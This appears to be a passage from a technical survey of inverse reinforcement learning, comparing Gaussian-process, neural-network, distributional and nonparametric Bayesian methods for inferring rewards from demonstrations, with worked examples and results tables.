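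Levine and colleagues also collected up to 16 demonstrations from people. GPIRL again recovered the intended policy more accurately than the other methods, and it did about as well as it had with simulated drivers. The researchers take this as a sign that the soft-optimal model describes human mistakes reasonably well. The people were trying to follow a rule chosen for them, so the test shows that GPIRL tolerates imperfect driving, but it doesn't show that the model fits people's own driving preferences.

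### Robot arms and continuous driving

GPIRL solves the whole decision problem every time it adjusts the reward, which is impractical for a robot arm with many joints. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, kept the Gaussian process but replaced the likelihood with an approximation that looks only at paths close to the expert's. It favours rewards under which small changes to the expert's actions would lower the total, and lower it steeply:

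log P(actions) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H| − constant.

The vector g contains the slopes of the total reward with respect to each action, and the matrix H describes its curvature. At a peak, g is zero, and a sharper peak has a larger |−H|. With linearised dynamics, computation time grows only in proportion to path length. The expert doesn't have to find the best route overall, so a driver who takes every corner perfectly still provides useful data even if the route is longer than necessary.

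In a simple navigation task, a linear reward with 25 suitable features needed fewer demonstrations than the Gaussian process. For a two-joint arm, Levine and Koltun replaced these features with the position of the arm's tip, and only the Gaussian process could learn the reward. It also worked for arms with up to eight joints and 16 state variables.

They learned three driving styles from 13-second human demonstrations in a simulator with continuous steering and pedals. The table compares paths from the learned rewards with human drives not used in training. The times show how long the car was within two car lengths of another car.

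| Style | Driver | Average speed (km/h) | Seconds behind another car | Seconds in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Tailgating | Learned | 97.5 | 111.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailgating | Human | 115.3 | 99.5 | 7.0 |

The styles are easy to tell apart, and the aggressive agent drives at very nearly the same speed as the person did. But the evasive agent spends 60% longer close behind other cars than the person did. The method also requires deterministic dynamics and smoothly varying features, so it would work poorly with a binary collision indicator.

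### Gaussian processes and neural networks

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared their deep maximum-entropy method with GPIRL on objectworld and Binaryworld, using experts who acted at random 30% of the time. On objectworld, GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it. States at similar distances from the coloured objects usually have similar rewards in objectworld, which fits the assumption built into GPIRL's kernel.

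On Binaryworld the assumption is wrong. Turning one more cell blue can change the count from four to five, which reverses the reward. Two neighbourhoods with four blue cells each have the same reward but can differ in eight of their nine cells. If every cell has a relevance weight of 0.5, the prior correlation is 0.78 for the first pair and 0.14 for the second. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, because all nine cells matter equally. Very large weights would make every neighbourhood independent, so GPIRL would have to learn the rewards of all 512 separately.

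GPIRL therefore gave accurate rewards to some of the neighbourhoods in the demonstrations but inaccurate rewards to unfamiliar ones. Its reward was also too smooth overall, and the network did much better.

The network also scales better than GPIRL. Once trained, it takes the same time to compute a reward however many demonstrations it learned from. The computation GPIRL needs depends on the number of chosen points, which normally grows with the demonstrations and with the complexity of the reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues consider the network's need for more data unimportant for robots that collect it automatically. That may hold for a car that records its owner's daily driving, but not for a task where each demonstration takes a skilled operator an hour. Training the network still requires planning after each update, as GPIRL does.

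Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, tried to keep the data requirement small by adding a second Gaussian process. The first process maps the original features to new ones, and the second maps those to rewards. On Binaryworld, states with the same reward formed clusters in the new features, although they were mixed together in the original ones. GPIRL and the deeper model both did well on the training grids, but the deeper model did much better on new ones. The comparison didn't include a neural network, so it doesn't show whether learning features with a Gaussian process takes less data than learning them with a neural network.

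### Gaussian processes and trees

A Gaussian process changes its reward gradually unless the kernel allows for a threshold, so small improvements usually increase the agent's reward. A tree's reward is constant within each leaf and jumps at the boundaries, so a tree needs just one split to represent a reward with two constant regions. Levine and colleagues note that two well-placed points could also represent such a reward, but the right locations aren't known in advance.

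The relevance weights provide some of the readability of a tree because they show which features matter, but not how. High weights on speed and police distance are equally consistent with a driver who slows down near the police and one who speeds up. The weights also depend on units, so measuring a distance in kilometres instead of metres multiplies its weight by a million. To see how the features affect the reward, a person has to plot it for different combinations of feature values.

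Inverting K takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points, so doubling the points makes this step take about eight times as long. On a 32-by-32 grid, using 128 points instead of all 1,024 states reduces the inversion time by a factor of about 512. Predicting the rewards then takes time proportional to the number of states. FIRL doesn't use this matrix, but it solves a quadratic program with one unknown per state.

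Bui and colleagues left GPIRL out of a test on 1,832 taxi trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge because it required too much computation. Each destination was a separate planning problem, but their linear methods also had to solve these problems, so GPIRL's extra computation presumably comes from its larger number of unknowns. The researchers also preferred linear weights for explaining how travel time affects drivers.

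### The distribution that GPIRL leaves out

GPIRL starts with a distribution over rewards but uses only its mean, both in training and in new environments. Including the variance in training would require averaging the probability of the demonstrations over many reward functions, and that average has no closed form. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation* (2017) uses the mean for the same reason, and Jin and colleagues also use single estimates for prediction.

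An agent in the corridor's imaginary fourth cell would therefore treat the predicted reward of 0.62 as certain, although its standard deviation is 0.79. Levine and colleagues suggest using the variance to build cautious policies, or to ask the expert for demonstrations where the reward is uncertain. The variance would still be too small, because it is calculated as if the rewards at the chosen points were known. In the example, cells 1 and 3 have zero variance, but in IRL their rewards are only estimates, and many other values may fit the demonstrations. A full posterior would also have to cover the rewards at the chosen points and the relevance weights.

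Experts tend to avoid places with low rewards, so ordinary demonstrations contain little information about those places. Lee, Choi and Oh developed a Gaussian-process method that gets some of this information by also learning from demonstrations of what not to do.

Recent work still describes rewards with Gaussian processes. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, presents Bayesian IRL as estimating a Gaussian-process reward from noisy reward values, again using the posterior mean. This summarizes the regression step but omits the hardest part of the problem, which is inferring rewards from demonstrations that contain actions and no reward values. Bajgar and colleagues' QVIRL (2026) applies a related idea to Q-values and, unlike GPIRL, uses the variances.

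## Rewards that are random or differ between demonstrators

The variance in a Gaussian process or a Bayesian posterior describes uncertainty about one fixed reward, and more demonstrations reduce that uncertainty wherever the reward affects behaviour. "A distribution over rewards" can also mean that the reward itself is random, like the payout of a slot machine, and stays random however many demonstrations there are. Or it can mean that the reward differs between demonstrations, because they come from several experts who want different things or from one expert who pursues several subgoals in turn.

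### Three readings of the same recordings

Suppose a learner has 20 recordings from the corridor, all starting in cell 2. In ten of them the expert goes right and stays in cell 3, and in the other ten it goes left and stays in cell 1. The experts make no mistakes, and the learner doesn't know who was acting in each recording.

| Reading | What the learner infers | What more data do | Prediction for a start in cell 1 |
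|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed reward | both ends are equally good, (1, 0, 1) | remove the uncertainty | stays in cell 1 |
| A reward that is random at each step | both ends have the same mean reward | fix the mean, but the reward stays random | stays in cell 1 |
| Several experts | half want cell 3 and half want cell 1 | fix each reward and the size of each group | half walk to cell 3 |

If there really are two groups, their rewards are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). Averaging them gives (0.5, 0, 0.5), which neither group has. An agent that starts in cell 1 and maximizes this average reward stays there. For someone who wants cell 3, staying is worth 0, while moving to cell 3 would be worth 8.1.

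A learner that looks for groups can just as easily make the opposite mistake and take a single expert who likes both ends for two experts. Under both explanations, each recording that starts in cell 2 has a probability of about one half, so more of these recordings won't separate the explanations, but recordings that start in cell 1 will. Knowing who made each recording also helps, because someone who goes left one day and right the next doesn't fit either group.

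A learner that mistakes differences between experts for randomness in the reward underestimates how much the value of a state can vary. If it models each end as giving 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step, staying in cell 1 would be worth about 5, with a standard deviation of only 1.1, because good and bad draws average out. In fact, staying there is worth 10 to experts in one group and 0 to experts in the other.

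### What behaviour reveals about a random reward

Suppose cell 3 always gives 1, while cell 1 gives a new random reward at each step, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Staying at either end has an expected total of 10. Optimal, Boltzmann and soft-optimal experts all choose by expected totals, so they would behave the same way if the standard deviation were 0 or 100. Their demonstrations contain no information about the spread, and any spread that a learner reports comes from its prior. (This assumes that the expert doesn't see each reward before choosing, unlike the agents in economists' models.)

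An expert who dislikes risk does respond to the spread. Suppose the expert maximises CVaR at the 5% level, which here means the average over the worst 5% of random outcomes, not the worst 5% of candidate rewards. If the rewards are Gaussian, staying in cell 1 has a CVaR of 5.3 and cell 3 has 10, so the expert goes right. But a fixed reward of 0.53 in cell 1 would also make staying there worth 5.3, so the expert would make the same choice.

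An observer needs to see choices that involve different amounts of risk to separate the two explanations. One visit to the random cell has a CVaR of −1.06, while a long stay has a positive CVaR because the draws average out. An expert who refuses a single visit but accepts a long stay can't have a fixed reward for that cell. The observer still has to know how the expert weighs risk to infer this.

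### Distributional IRL

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) learns a random reward from recorded demonstrations alone. For each state and action, a network outputs a probability distribution over rewards, such as a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation. The program draws a reward from this distribution at every step and adds up the discounted draws to sample the total reward for the expert and for the learner's policy.

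Standard IRL looks for rewards under which the expert's expected total is at least as high as the policy's. Wu and colleagues require more, namely that the expert's total be at least as likely as the policy's to exceed any given threshold. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. The method measures how far a reward falls short of it:

∫ [F_E(z) − F_π(z)]₊ dz = ∫ [F_π⁻¹(v) − F_E⁻¹(v)]₊ dv.

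F(z) is the probability that a total is at most z, F⁻¹(v) is the total at quantile v, and [x]₊ replaces negative numbers with 0. The second form only requires sorting the samples. Suppose the expert's totals are 4, 6 and 8 and the policy's are 1, 7 and 10. Both average 6, so comparing means shows no difference. Subtracting the expert's sorted totals from the policy's gives −3, 1 and 2, so the violation is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.

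Training alternates between two updates. One changes the reward distribution to reduce the violation, with a penalty for moving away from a prior. The other changes the policy to maximise a risk measure plus entropy. The designer chooses the risk measure, and the main experiments use CVaR at the 5% level.

That choice greatly affects what the method can learn. Once the policy matches the expert, the two have the same distribution of totals under any reward, so the violation is zero whatever the spread. The method must therefore learn about the spread from the prior and from which rewards would make a policy with the chosen risk measure act like the expert. The paper's convergence theorems also use a version of the risk measure that applies to one step at a time. Each reward distribution then affects behaviour only through a single risk-adjusted number, and a fixed reward equal to that number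 would explain the expert equally well. The practical algorithm applies the risk measure to the whole total, so it may be able to distinguish a random reward from a fixed one.

Wu and colleagues describe their result as one reward distribution compatible with the demonstrations, given the prior, the family of distributions and the dominance objective. They don't claim that demonstrations determine a unique reward.

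### Experiments with risk-averse experts

The first test was a five-by-five grid with two goals. One gave a reliable reward and the other a random reward with mean 1 and variance 1. A risk-averse expert chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method found both goals and the higher variance at the random one. A Bayesian IRL baseline, which assumes a fixed reward, found the means reasonably well but not the variance. The same ten demonstrations would also fit an expert who simply likes one goal less, or ten people, one of whom has different tastes. The method reached the right answer partly because its risk measure matched the expert's.

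The second test used recordings of mice exploring an arena without explicit rewards. Wu and colleagues treated behaviours such as grooming and sniffing as states, and the next behaviour as the action. They compared the learned rewards with dopamine measurements that were not used in training. The mean rewards correlated with mean dopamine at about 0.3, and the shapes of the distributions matched better than the baseline's did. The best version used a skewed distribution with a single peak, although the paper describes the dopamine distributions as often having several peaks. The data came from more than one mouse, so part of the spread may reflect differences between animals.

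The third test used simulated robots with occasional large penalties. The half-cheetah, for example, lost 70 points with probability 0.1 at each step above a certain speed. An expert who maximises the expected total would treat this exactly like a certain penalty of 7. The experts in the test were risk-averse, and each method learned from ten demonstrations:

| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
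|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional IRL, Gaussian rewards | 3,469 | 886 | 1,526 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 2,828 | 346 | 1,321 |
| ValueDICE, which uses expected totals | 1,259 | 260 | 798 |
| Expert | 3,540 | 892 | 1,478 |

Assuming the wrong attitude to risk lowered the score substantially. On half-cheetah, it fell from 3,540 with CVaR at 5% to 2,851 at 90%, which is nearly risk-neutral, and to 445 with a strongly risk-seeking measure. (The 3,540 differs from the 3,469 in the main results and equals the expert's score, so one of the figures may be a copying error.) Wu and colleagues suggest learning the risk measure from the demonstrations in future work. That would make the method easier to apply but add another unknown that could explain the demonstrations in place of the spread.

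### Stochastic IRL

Ju (2019), in *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learns a distribution over the weights of reward features. The distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, and each round of the method has three steps:

- draw many weight vectors from the current mixture
- pair each one with a random subset of at least 95% of the demonstrations, and improve it by gradient ascent on the maximum-entropy likelihood
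- fit a new mixture to the improved vectors.

The number of draws doubles each round until the mixture stops changing.

Ju's method doesn't separate experts, so the three Gaussians in the experiments don't represent three kinds of expert. Each subset of the 20 corridor recordings leaves out at most one, so it contains at least nine from each group. If gradient ascent converges, every weight vector describes someone who likes both ends about equally. The spread of the weight vectors shows how much they depend on the starting point and on which few recordings the method drops. This is closest to uncertainty about one fixed reward, although it isn't a posterior.

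On a ten-by-ten objectworld, the loss in value compared with the true reward was 33.7 for the mean of the learned distribution and 48.9 for ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. With neural-network rewards, the losses were 11.3 and 31.1. Ju says the random draws help the method escape poor local solutions. That could explain the result for networks, but Ju describes the optimisation within each draw as convex, so a linear reward shouldn't have poor local solutions.

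Ju also drew weight vectors from the distribution and kept only those with a small loss under the true reward, which a real learner doesn't know. This left several different vectors that all performed well. The distribution therefore contains some good rewards, but the test doesn't show that a typical draw is good.

### Grouping whole trajectories

If several experts made the recordings, a learner could infer a separate reward from each recording. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) does this with a prior that all the rewards share. But one recording may contain too little information, and the method doesn't pool recordings from people who want the same thing. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues pooled them with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between assigning recordings to groups and fitting a reward to each group. The designer has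 to choose how many groups to allow.

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Choi and Kim infer the number of groups with a Dirichlet process. Under this prior, a recording joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant α. The learner multiplies each of these probabilities by the likelihood of the recording under that group's reward.

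Suppose ten corridor recordings are in the cell 1 group and nine are in the cell 3 group, and the experts are Boltzmann with β = 1. A new recording shows one step right from cell 2. If we ignore the possibility that it belongs to a new group, it belongs to the cell 3 group with probability (9 × 0.85)/(9 × 0.85 + 10 × 0.15), or about 83%. If the expert then pushes right three more times in cell 3, the probability rises to 98%.

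The method alternates between reassigning recordings and adjusting each group's reward, using the gradient of the posterior to choose promising changes. Choi and Kim tested it on a simulated highway with three drivers. Two liked high speed, one in the left lane and one in the right, and the third drove more slowly and liked hitting other cars. The learner had three recordings of each:

| Method | Value lost | Groups found | Value lost on a new recording |
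|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL on each recording separately | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| EM, at most three groups | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| EM, at most six groups | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when it was limited to the correct number of groups, because it often merged two drivers and got stuck. Merging drivers with opposing rewards gave much worse results than learning from each recording separately.

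In a Mario game, the method sorted 12 recordings of four players into five groups. It put one of the coin collector's recordings with the expert player's, and it used two groups for the player who liked killing enemies. The learned rewards were still easy to recognise. For example, the coin collector's reward was positive for coins and negative for killing enemies.

Grouping demonstrations correctly by expert doesn't guarantee correct rewards. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, mixed ten recordings of an expert who liked red objects with ten of one who liked blue. Their sampler separated the two sets perfectly. But with all weight vectors scaled to length 1, the recovered weights were on average 1.36 from the true ones, close to the 1.41 between two such vectors at right angles. A single reward fitted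 to all the recordings was 1.19 from the nearest true one. The grid contained no blue objects, so the demonstrations couldn't show whether the second expert liked blue or only disliked red.

With a third kind of expert, the sampler often put recordings in the wrong group. Its adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect grouping and about 0 for random grouping, fell to between 0.48 and 0.58. Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute this to experts with different rewards taking similar paths. Grouping can only separate preferences that lead to different behaviour in the recorded environment.

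Other methods replace the Boltzmann model of the expert with a maximum-entropy one. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines the maximum-entropy model with neural-network rewards and infers the number of groups.

### Splitting a trajectory into subgoals

Choi and Kim assume that the reward stays the same throughout a recording. This assumption fails for a guard who keeps walking back and forth between the two ends of the corridor. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) instead assigns each recorded step to a subgoal, using the same kind of prior. A subgoal's reward is a positive constant in one state and zero elsewhere. The method can assign the guard's rightward steps to a subgoal in cell 3 and the leftward steps to one in cell 1.

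Simple rewards make the method fast. It considers only states that the expert visited, and solves the MDP once for each before it starts sampling. On a 20-by-20 grid, this preparation took 15.3 seconds, compared with about half a second for three older methods. Each round then took 0.21 seconds, compared with 1.2 to 3.3 seconds for the older methods, so after about 16 rounds the method had taken no more total time than any of them.

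In another test on the same grid, the expert visited three subgoals and then returned to its starting point, which counted as a fourth. Michini and How's new method found all four, while Abbeel and Ng's method, maximum margin planning and Bayesian IRL all kept mispredicting the expert's actions. The test favoured the new method because Michini and How had generated the data from subgoals. On data from a single reward, the new method performed about as well as the others.

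Because the method ignores the order of the steps, it can misinterpret an expert's behavior. Suppose an expert only wants to be in cell 2. Every move from cell 2 leads to one of the ends, so the expert steps to a random end and comes straight back. In the long run, its recordings contain the same state-action pairs as the guard's, in the same proportions. The method therefore can't distinguish the two, even though the guard always alternates between the ends and this expert returns to the same end half the time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) proposes a successor that models subgoals in time as well as space.
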